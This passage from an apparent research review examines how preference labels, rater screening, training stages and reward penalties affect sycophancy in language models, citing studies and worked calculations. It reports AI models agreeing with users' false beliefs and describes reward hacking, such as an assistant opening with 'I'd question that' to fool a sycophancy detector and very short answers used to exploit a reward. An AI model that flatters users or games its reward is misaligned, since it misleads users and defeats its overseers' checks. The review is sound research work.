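Ben is more accurate than Ana but scores worse, and his score is barely better than he would get by saying 50% every time. For a rater who is right a fraction p of the time and always states probability q, the score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration. If Ben learned to say 75%, this penalty would be zero and his score would fall to 0.1875, which is better than Ana's, so he may be worth training instead of rejecting.

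Overconfidence does the most damage when a developer weights votes by confidence. If raters make independent mistakes, the correct weight for each vote is its log-odds. Ben's 99% counts for 4.6 and Ana's 70% for 0.85, so he can outvote five people like her. At his real accuracy, his vote should count for 1.1, and two people like Ana should outvote him. Weights based on accuracy measured with gold items are safer. Even then the benefit may be small, as it was when Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence after a debate.

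*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives some evidence that gold items identify good raters. Ninety people each did nine annotation tasks, including two gold items, with a bonus for getting both gold items right. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other tasks. Realistic gold items separated good raters from poor ones better than items labelled as attention checks. But with only two gold items, a rater guessing between two options would get both right a quarter of the time. Even with 20 gold items, the measured accuracy of a rater who is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

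Gold items also discourage carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, even well-meaning raters will start giving random answers to save effort. Self-agreement is a separate problem from carelessness, because a careful rater can hold a false belief.

### Testing raters on what they believe

A rater can be well calibrated on neutral questions but badly calibrated on contested ones. Suppose a biased rater reports 85% confidence on every item, and is right on 85% of neutral items but only 30% of items where the truth contradicts the rater's own belief. An unbiased rater reports 80% confidence on every item and is right on 80% of both kinds.

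| Gold items | Biased rater's Brier score | Unbiased rater's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% neutral, 5% contradicting the rater's belief | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| Half neutral, half contradicting the rater's belief | 0.320 | 0.160 |

The nearly neutral test favours the biased rater. To avoid this, the developer can ask raters many questions, such as whether muscle turns into fat, a few days before the test and then choose each rater's gold items based on their answers. The test should also include items on which the rater's belief is correct. Otherwise, a rater who had learned to vote against their first instinct would do well.

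The items should also be difficult. Gemalmaz and Yin, in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2021), asked 110 crowdworkers whether 12 statements about gun control were factual claims or opinions. Across all 12, the workers' politics had no significant relationship with the direction of their mistakes (a correlation of magnitude 0.09). On the three hardest statements, the correlation was 0.26 and statistically significant. That is still weak and based on three statements, but it would not have shown up in a test with only easy items.

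### How OpenAI screened its contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes four criteria that OpenAI used to select the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive;
- how often their rankings of answers agreed with the researchers' rankings;
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response;
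- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about.

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. The last criterion comes closest to testing whether raters know the limits of their knowledge, but it measures comfort, and OpenAI didn't describe checking whether comfortable raters were more often right. None of the criteria involved comparing stated confidence with accuracy.

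The selected raters were fairly uniform in some ways. *Decoding Alignment* reports that about three-quarters were under 35, 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and just over half were based in Southeast Asia. The paper found no comparable information for GPT-4 and later work.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Gold items need known answers, which are expensive to prepare and don't exist for questions of value. Consistency is easier to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues measured it in 100 people's 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts were. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

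inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference.

Removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority classified a prompt as harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the average by only about half as much.

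The result shows that filtering can change what a dataset rewards. The prompts had no correct classifications, so it can't show whether the filtered labels are better. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the labels on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some labels were evidently so close that any change of raters could reverse them. The ratio also counts every difference within a theme as inconsistency, although some prompts about self-harm are more dangerous than others.

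Repeating items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Background information doesn't seem to be a substitute, since demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency.

When screening for agreement bias, a filter that selects for consistency can keep the wrong raters. A rater convinced that muscle turns into fat will give the same wrong answer every time, while one with doubts may waver. Opinion swaps also fail to detect the convinced rater.

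### Why majority voting keeps a shared bias

Collecting more labels doesn't help when raters lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for the share of labels that favour a particular answer:

observed share = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share without the bias, f is the fraction of labels it affects, and δ is how far it moves those labels. Their paper is about raters under psychological strain and uses illustrative numbers, but the arithmetic also applies to shared beliefs.

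Suppose 40% of raters hold a misconception and choose the accurate answer 10% of the time, while the other raters are unbiased and choose it 60% of the time. Then p₀ = 0.60, f = 0.40 and δ = −0.50, so the accurate answer gets 40% of the labels. The table shows how often a majority vote would choose it.

| Raters per pair | Vote correct, no shared bias | Vote correct, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
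| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Independent mistakes cancel out as the number of raters grows, but the shift f × δ stays the same, so a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

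A shared bias can matter even if it never reverses a majority. Moving the share of labels that favor an answer from 50% to 53% raises the answer's fitted score by 0.12 relative to its rival. If this shift occurs across a class of prompts, the reward model learns a small but steady preference for that kind of answer.

In the example, screening raters by how often they agree with the majority would remove the better raters, because people with the misconception side with the majority 90% of the time and the others only 40% of the time. The developer can instead use gold items to identify who holds the misconception. Giving those people a quarter of the normal weight reduces their effective share, f, from 40% to about 14% and raises the accurate answer's share to 53%. Because weighting works by reducing f, it can't help when every rater has the same false belief.

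### Modelling each rater's leaning

Gemalmaz and Yin tried to estimate raters' leanings from the labels alone, without gold items. In their model, the chance that a worker calls a statement factual is

P("factual") = e^(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + p × z])

The worker's politics, c, and the statement's politics, s, both run from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The truth, z, is 0 for a factual statement and 1 for an opinion. The worker's resistance to bias, p, runs from 0 (judges only by politics) to 1 (judges only by the truth). Raising a makes everyone less likely to say "factual". With a = 2 and p = 0.5, a very liberal worker would call a very liberal opinion factual 37% of the time, and a very conservative worker 14% of the time.

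The algorithm starts with guesses for these values and estimates how likely each statement is to be factual. It then adjusts the values to fit the labels better and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In effect, it gives less weight to a worker's "factual" label when the statement suits that worker's politics.

On the gun-control labels, this method was almost always more accurate than seven others, including majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of workers. But there were only 12 statements, so each one changes accuracy by about 8 percentage points. In simulations, the method helped most when workers were polarised. When most leaned the same way, it did about as well as the best existing methods, because there was less disagreement to learn from. The model assumes that everyone's politics fit on one scale, and that workers never reject a factual statement that matches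 their politics exactly.

Other results on weighting are mixed. Wallace and Cai weighted labels by users' voting patterns in subjective tasks and beat majority voting by 20 points in F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that majority voting beat most such models on many real datasets. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* argues that existing methods don't adequately model correlation between workers, a serious gap if the aim is to correct shared misconceptions. A developer should compare any weighting method with a plain majority vote on gold items before using it.

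### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec proposed a different solution in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, with a score of

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

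A later version uses the same idea to choose the answer most likely to be true. It can favour a correct minority if people who know the truth also know that many others don't. Suppose 40% of raters know that muscle doesn't turn into fat and predict that 30% of raters will say so. The other 60% think it obviously does and predict that only 10% will disagree with them. The average prediction is 18%. Because the correct answer is more common than predicted, the method chooses it even though most raters gave the other answer.

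With these predictions, the method works as long as more than one rater in eight knows the truth. Below that, the misconception becomes the surprisingly common answer. The method could also fail if informed raters didn't realise how widespread the misconception was. *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the later version, points out that the method has a big advantage over prediction markets because nobody running it ever needs to learn the correct answer.

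*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the original scoring by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and people paid by their scores made fewer such claims. This is encouraging because claiming to know a nonexistent term is a clear failure to recognise one's own ignorance. But the payment rewards honesty, so it gives raters no reason to change a false answer they sincerely believe. For preference labels, the more useful part of the method may be its extra question, "What share of other raters will choose this answer?"

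### Tracing biased labels from a small trusted set

Another approach is to find the labels that push the reward model away from trusted judgements. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, started with a trusted set of 171 comparisons from hh-rlhf in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. They then used an influence function to estimate how much the reward model's errors on this set would grow if a given training label were weighted slightly more.

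To test the method, the researchers reversed 4.17% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons so that the reversed labels favoured the more sycophantic answer. A reversed label had a higher influence score than an ordinary one 71% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The method also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. It was still imprecise, because catching 80% of the reversed labels meant also flagging 51% of the others. A developer would have to review about 7,800 labels to find 500 reversed ones.

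The researchers also applied the method to the original, unaltered labels. Four people compared the answers without seeing the original choices, and disagreed with 55 of the 100 most suspicious labels and 33 of 100 random ones. The method therefore found real problems, but whether a label is wrong is partly a matter of taste. In a parallel test on bias towards long answers, reviewers disagreed with only 13 of 100 random labels from the same source.

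Reversing the most suspicious labels changed the reward model's accuracy as follows:

| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy, trusted set | Accuracy, set where the better answer was more agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| 2.09% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| 4.17% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| 6.26% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on the trusted set is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used that same set to decide which labels to reverse. The loss in the last column suggests that heavy correction lowered the model's reward for appropriate agreement.

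A developer who records which rater gave each label could average each rater's influence scores and use the averages to decide whom to retrain or down-weight. Min and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulation, where a non-expert changed how much weight they gave to qualities such as correctness and length. This raised agreement with an expert's labels by 15.8%, but nobody has shown that real raters could use the scores in the same way.

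### Whether screening selects for the screener's opinions

Critics can object that these methods only teach raters to agree with the developer instead of the user, and some screening does work that way. Candidates to label data for *Llama 2* (2023) had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that included sensitive topics. In another test, they had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Such tests would fail candidates who disagreed for good reasons and help those who shared the team's misconceptions. The same problem affects trusted sets. When Min and colleagues looked for length bias with a trusted set that favoured long answers, their method did much worse than chance because it treated the unbiased labels as suspicious.

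Outsiders can check the answer to a factual gold item. A Brier score also doesn't require raters to share the developer's view. Someone who doubts the official answer can say 50% and lose only 0.25 on that item, while someone who is confidently wrong loses much more.

Questions of value have no correct answer to score against, so developers should leave them out of the test and recruit raters with varied views. Choosing the factual items also involves judgement. A test made up of misconceptions common among conservatives would disproportionately remove conservatives, even if every answer in its key were correct. If one group fails much more often than another, the developer should check which items caused the gap and whether the test includes as many of the other group's common misconceptions.

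## The case for acting somewhere other than the labels

Better raters can improve only what an assistant learns from preference labels. That will do little if the assistant is already sycophantic before it sees any labels, or if labels that look accurate can still make it more sycophantic. Evidence now supports both possibilities, and some researchers would rather correct the reward than try to improve the raters.

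### Sycophancy before preference training

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then train it to imitate example answers to prompts (supervised fine-tuning), and only then train it on preferences. Companies usually release just the finished assistant, so outsiders can't tell which stage made it sycophantic.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three small open models whose developers had released a copy, or checkpoint, after each training stage. They ran the same three tests on every checkpoint. The change in score from one checkpoint to the next estimates what the stage between them added or removed.

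- **Giving in on facts.** The model answered maths and medical questions. When it was right, the researchers replied with arguments for a specific wrong answer, some backed by invented citations. The score is the share of these rebuttals after which the model's answer was wrong.
- **Matching opinions.** A user described their background and beliefs, then asked which of two positions the model supported. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50%.
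- **Social sycophancy.** On prompts from ELEPHANT, the score combines how often the model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in on facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Giving in on facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
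| Giving in on facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Matching opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Matching opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

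In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3. Across all nine, the average increase was only about 0.3 points.

Other training stages made much bigger differences. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a final stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems and uses no preferences. Preference training lowered the scores of two of the three models on the test of giving in on facts, which comes closest to measuring sycophancy in the sense of endorsing something false.

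Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers that agree with a user from answers that disagree, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all fine-tuning data.

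This is weaker evidence than the checkpoint scores, because the direction may partly pick up cheerful wording or named characters. OLMo 3's top dataset is maths word problems, such as one about a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighing his cows, where there is nobody to flatter. In each model's preference data, the preferred answers also scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones, so those preferences favoured whatever it measures.

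### What comparing checkpoints can't show

The method measures the effect of preference training with the labels these developers used, so it can't show what better labels would have done. If a model agrees with mistaken users 85% of the time both before and after preference training, training with those labels didn't cause the problem, but it didn't fix it either.

Increases in agreement are also harder to detect in a model that already agrees often. In Shapira and colleagues' formula for light optimisation, the change in agreement is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is how often the model already agrees. At SmolLM3's 91.8%, the same labels would change agreement only about 30% as much as they would at 50%.

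The preferences came from AI models. OLMo 3's developers built about half of their pairs by always preferring an answer from Qwen3-32B to one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, they used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Tülu 3's developers also used an AI judge, and SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's prompts and pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about labels from paid human raters at a large company. In a small check of about 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, Yang and colleagues found that the reply Reddit users preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction in about 52% of pairs, but Reddit votes aren't labels from trained raters either.

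Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, through the fine-tuning data. Much of that data was written by AI models that their developers had trained on preferences. If biased human labels made those AI models more agreeable, the models fine-tuned on the data could learn agreeableness by imitation, and the comparison would attribute it to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

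OpenAI concluded that user ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update, so late human feedback does seem to have mattered in that case.

### Agreement that spreads through neutral preference data

In a different test, preference training more than doubled OLMo 3's sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. They challenged each correct answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before preference training and 31.6% after it.

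The type of pushback probably explains much of the conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals always argued for a particular wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues named a wrong option in the challenge, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after. Preference training had made it give in to vague objections, but a test using only specific ones would not have shown this. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training made the model slightly less likely to give in to pushback.

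The increase in OLMo 3 is surprising because its preference data seems harmless. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found only 11 in which the user made a factual correction, none of which showed the assistant wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge how far each answer endorsed the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

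These labels are good by the usual measures. If we trust Claude's judgements, they were 89.4% accurate when the user was wrong and 87.3% accurate when the user was right, an agreement gap of about −2 points. They would have passed an audit for agreement bias, yet training on the dataset made the model much more likely to abandon correct answers.

The explanation lies in who wrote the answers. Suppose one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. The score that best explains these labels for any answer y is

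ln(probability that C writes y / probability that R writes y)

This rewards whatever C does more often than R, including behaviour that never appears in the data. Qwen3-32B gave in to vague challenges 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B did so 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about 22. The implied reward for giving in is therefore about ln(22) = 3.1, even if no pair shows either model giving in.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became. The trained model gave in more than a third of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were preferred, but only 0.6% of the time when the two models in that pair switched roles.

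The reversal teaches the assistant to imitate the weaker model, so it isn't a practical remedy. The assistant's accuracy on a broad set of exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it more often ran out of space before answering.

Cleaning the labels by content did not work either. The researchers removed up to 60,000 of the pairs for which the model's internal activity best matched the change in behaviour, and sycophancy did not fall. About 75,000 random pairs of Qwen answers reproduced the full effect, so a developer could discard most of the 260,000 pairs and still have the problem. The signal is a small difference spread over many ordinary answers, so a rater or filter that examines one pair at a time cannot detect it.

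The same thing could happen with human raters. If a stronger model usually writes the better answer and also gives in to users more often, raters who choose correctly will mostly choose that model's answers. More accurate raters would do so more consistently, which could strengthen the effect. A developer can guard against this by recording which model wrote each answer and drawing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. Training on the part of OLMo 3's data that drew on 23 models produced a sycophancy rate of 21.1%, above the starting 12.5% but well below the rate with a single pair of models.

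This evidence comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of multiple-choice conversation. It concerns methods that train an assistant directly on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Training the assistant only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half the increase.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

If the labels can't be fixed, a developer can change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it.

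1. The starting model agrees a fraction q of the time, so the odds of agreement are q / (1 − q).
2. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is its score, and rescales. Call the average multiplier M₁ for agreeing answers and M₀ for correcting ones, weighting each answer by how often the starting model writes it. The odds of agreement become q / (1 − q) × M₁ / M₀.
3. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies M₁ by e^(−β × λ).
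4. The odds return to their starting value when e^(−β × λ) × M₁ / M₀ = 1, which gives λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β.

The corrected reward is

r − λ × A

on prompts with a false belief, and just r on all others. If M₁ is no larger than M₀, training isn't increasing agreement and λ is zero.

Suppose the model agrees 40% of the time, β is 1 and M₁ is 1.5 times M₀. Ordinary training raises the odds of agreement from 0.67 to 1, so the model agrees half the time. A penalty of ln(1.5), about 0.41, brings agreement back to 40%.

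Every agreeing answer loses the same amount of reward, so training can still favour clearer answers, both among those that agree and among the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement. Unlike the mixed-pair statistic, it works for strong optimisation as well as light. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also suggest using a single value for all prompts. This holds average agreement at its starting level but lets agreement rise on some prompts and fall on others.

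The penalty requires information that a reward model doesn't provide, including which beliefs are false. Without that information, the developer would also penalise an assistant for agreeing that the Earth is round. The penalty in *From Constitutions to Control* avoids this by comparing each answer with the assistant's reply to a neutral prompt.

The developer also needs a detector that identifies when an answer agrees with the user. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief just by leaving it unchallenged, so the detector will make mistakes. Training will favour answers that exploit those mistakes. For example, an assistant might learn to open with "I'd question that" and then give advice that assumes the user is right.

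If sycophancy mostly comes from earlier stages, the minimal penalty also won't remove it, because it only stops preference training from adding more. A model that starts out agreeing with 85% of false beliefs will still agree with 85%. A developer can use a larger λ to reduce agreement below its starting level, but in the example above, going from 40% to 10% would take a penalty of about 2.2 instead of 0.41. Shapira and colleagues have not tested how even the minimal penalty affects an assistant's other abilities.

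### Linear probes as agreement detectors

In an early test of this idea, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a weighted sum of a reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

The penalty was tested on feedback about 300 poems, using best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments per poem. The metric was how often comments were more positive than neutral feedback when the user liked the poem, minus how often they were more positive when the user disliked it. As the number of comments increased, this gap grew with the original reward from UltraRM, a model trained on both human and AI preferences, but shrank with the penalty.

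The result shows that a reward model can contain enough information to identify sycophancy even while rewarding it. But Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished answers. They did not train an assistant against the probe, which would give it far more opportunity to find the probe's weaknesses. Some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, so the test was fairly close to its training data. They left measuring any loss in answer quality to future work.

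A second reward model, Starling-RM, was trained only on AI-generated preferences. Selecting responses with this model reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

Probes also need care because they may detect a pattern in a model's activity that does not drive its scores. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, found a related problem in two widely used reward models, where a simple linear breakdown of the score did not predict which components affected it.

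Other designs split the reward into parts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) argues that a single score can be about as high for a sycophantic answer as for a correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct one. Its method scores several qualities separately, but it also needs a rule that gives no reward to answers under 60 words, because very short answers had become a way to exploit the reward.

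OpenAI used a correction of this general kind in training GPT-5. According to a passage from the GPT-5 system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations similar to real use and used the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 system card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy, but other parts of the training also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to this signal alone.

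### Why better labels might still be needed

People who favour better labelling can reply that a penalty needs good labels too. The first version of Papadatos and Freedman's probe training used only questions of opinion, which taught the probe to treat all agreement as sycophantic. They had to add examples with known answers, labelling agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. If the people preparing such examples share a misconception, they won't list it as false, and the penalty won't discourage the assistant from endorsing it. If they mistakenly list a true belief as false, the penalty will push the assistant to deny it.

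The penalty needs far fewer trusted labels. The probe used about 400 examples, compared with 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3. Krumdick and colleagues' experts needed roughly an hour to write and check a reference answer. At that rate, 400 examples would take one person ten weeks and 260,000 would take about 130 years. A developer with only a little expert time may therefore do better to spend it on a detector. Some of that time has to go on fresh examples during training, to check that the assistant hasn't learned to fool the detector.

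The other reply is that preference training can remove sycophancy that earlier stages introduced, and sometimes already does. Yang and colleagues report that on ELEPHANT's paired disputes, SmolLM3 told both sides they were not at fault in 71% of cases before preference training and 47% after. Some of this drop may come from replies with no readable verdict, which were counted as not sycophantic. The developers then merged the model with an earlier checkpoint, and the rate rose to about 61%.

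The amount of agreement with false beliefs that better labels could remove depends on how accurate they are. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 85% of the time, all answers of each kind score the same, and β is 1. If raters choose the correction in 60% of mixed pairs, training lowers agreement only to about 79%. If they choose it in 90%, agreement falls to about 39%. In this idealised case, accurate labels matter more when the starting rate is high, because ordinary labels barely reduce it.

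But those labels have to cover the right prompts. In OLMo 3's preference data, Claude judged that only about 6% of answers agreed with a stance the user had expressed, so the data had few examples that could teach the model when not to agree. A fair test of better labelling would start from one of the released fine-tuned checkpoints and train two copies on the same answers, with many mixed pairs added in which the user is wrong. One copy would use ordinary labels and the other would use labels from better-informed raters, so any difference between the copies would come from the labels.

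## Whether raters lack knowledge or prefer agreement

The right protocol depends on why raters choose false answers that agree with the user. They may not know the answers are false, or they may know and like the agreement anyway.

### What each explanation predicts

If lack of knowledge is the whole problem, giving raters references and evidence should close the agreement gap. If raters know the truth but prefer agreement, the gap should close only when the developer hides the opinion, changes the instructions or finds other raters.

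Hiding the user's opinion from raters can reduce their reward for agreement whether they lack knowledge or prefer agreement, because raters who don't know the answer may be trusting the user. A successful blind protocol therefore doesn't show that raters preferred agreement.

Sharma and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers err more on harder misconceptions favours the knowledge explanation, but it can't rule out a weak preference for agreement, because errors would rise with difficulty either way. For example, if raters' knowledge favours the correction by 3 on the log-odds scale for easy items and by 1 for hard ones, raters with no preference for agreement choose the false answer 5% of the time on easy items and 27% on hard ones. A constant preference for agreement worth 1 on the same scale raises those error rates to 12% and 50%. The finding does show that knowledge matters, and it makes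 it unlikely that raters prefer agreement strongly enough to override obvious facts.

### Agreement in three preference datasets

The largest comparison of human preference data comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the roughly 41,800 in which the user made at least one claim. They used an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to score how agreeable each answer was.

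The grader first assessed each of the user's claims, including whether it was valid, how open the user seemed to criticism and how much harm a wrong reply could do. It then scored the answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The margin is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
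|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties account for part of the difference between datasets. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

Agreement is often correct, so a positive margin isn't necessarily a bias. The grader also flagged agreement as inappropriate when the claim needed correcting or qualifying. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, only the preferred answer had this flag, and in 8.8%, only the rejected answer had it. The difference was about 2 percentage points in both Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf, and almost zero in Community Alignment.

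The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of claim. If raters cared only about accuracy, the margin would be positive when the user's claim was valid and negative when it was invalid.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
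| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment fits that pattern, though its margins are small. Chatbot Arena does not, and its margin of +23.4 on invalid moral claims is the study's best evidence that raters prefer agreement. Someone who wants to hear that a bad act was justified usually doesn't lack a fact that a reference answer could supply. But Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they may sincerely believe the claim, in which case their preference would be self-agreement.

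The margin also varied with the user's attitude. On contested claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +18.8 when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation, and +6.0 when the signals were mixed. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred to be challenged. This suggests that motives matter, though people who invite criticism probably also hold their beliefs less firmly, which makes them easier to correct.

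#### How reliable the grader is

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's flags for inappropriate agreement with human judgements. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and discussed the ones they disagreed on before settling their final labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 answers (92%). It flagged the other 24, which the majority considered acceptable. On a separate set of 99 examples, it matched an agreed expert label on 92.

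Those checks are weak evidence about the margins, which depend on which of two answers is more agreeable. When the researchers regraded pairs from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena with two other AI models, any two graders gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Every dataset's margin stayed positive under all three graders, and Community Alignment's was always the smallest. Random grading errors would shrink a margin towards zero, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

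#### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the protocol

It is unclear whether Community Alignment's collection procedure nearly eliminated the bias. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour, trained them, tested their attention and audited the reasons they gave for their choices. For the first turn of each conversation, a model instructed to represent diverse values wrote three answers together, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

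| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers | Users of a public website | Paid raters in five countries |
| Author of the prompt | The rater | The rater | The researchers or the rater |
| Answers to choose from | Two | Two, usually from different models | Four, deliberately varied |
| Examples with a claim about facts | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Examples with a claim about the user's own character or abilities | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |

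The prompts, models and raters differ along with the procedure, and any of them could explain the smaller margin. For instance, four answers that differ in values may be equally agreeable, which would produce many ties whatever the raters wanted. In Chatbot Arena, the more capable of the two models may also be the more agreeable, so a vote for better writing would count as a vote for agreement. Author-coupling can't be the whole explanation either, because raters wrote their own prompts in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, yet the margins on invalid moral claims were 20 points apart.

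Language doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin was still only +0.7 in the English part of Community Alignment. But among American raters in that dataset, it was +10.1 when the user made an invalid factual claim and −14.2 when the user made a contested claim about themselves. We would expect this pattern from people who don't want to flatter users but sometimes miss a factual error. The figures come from only about 125 and 89 choices, so they are suggestive at best.

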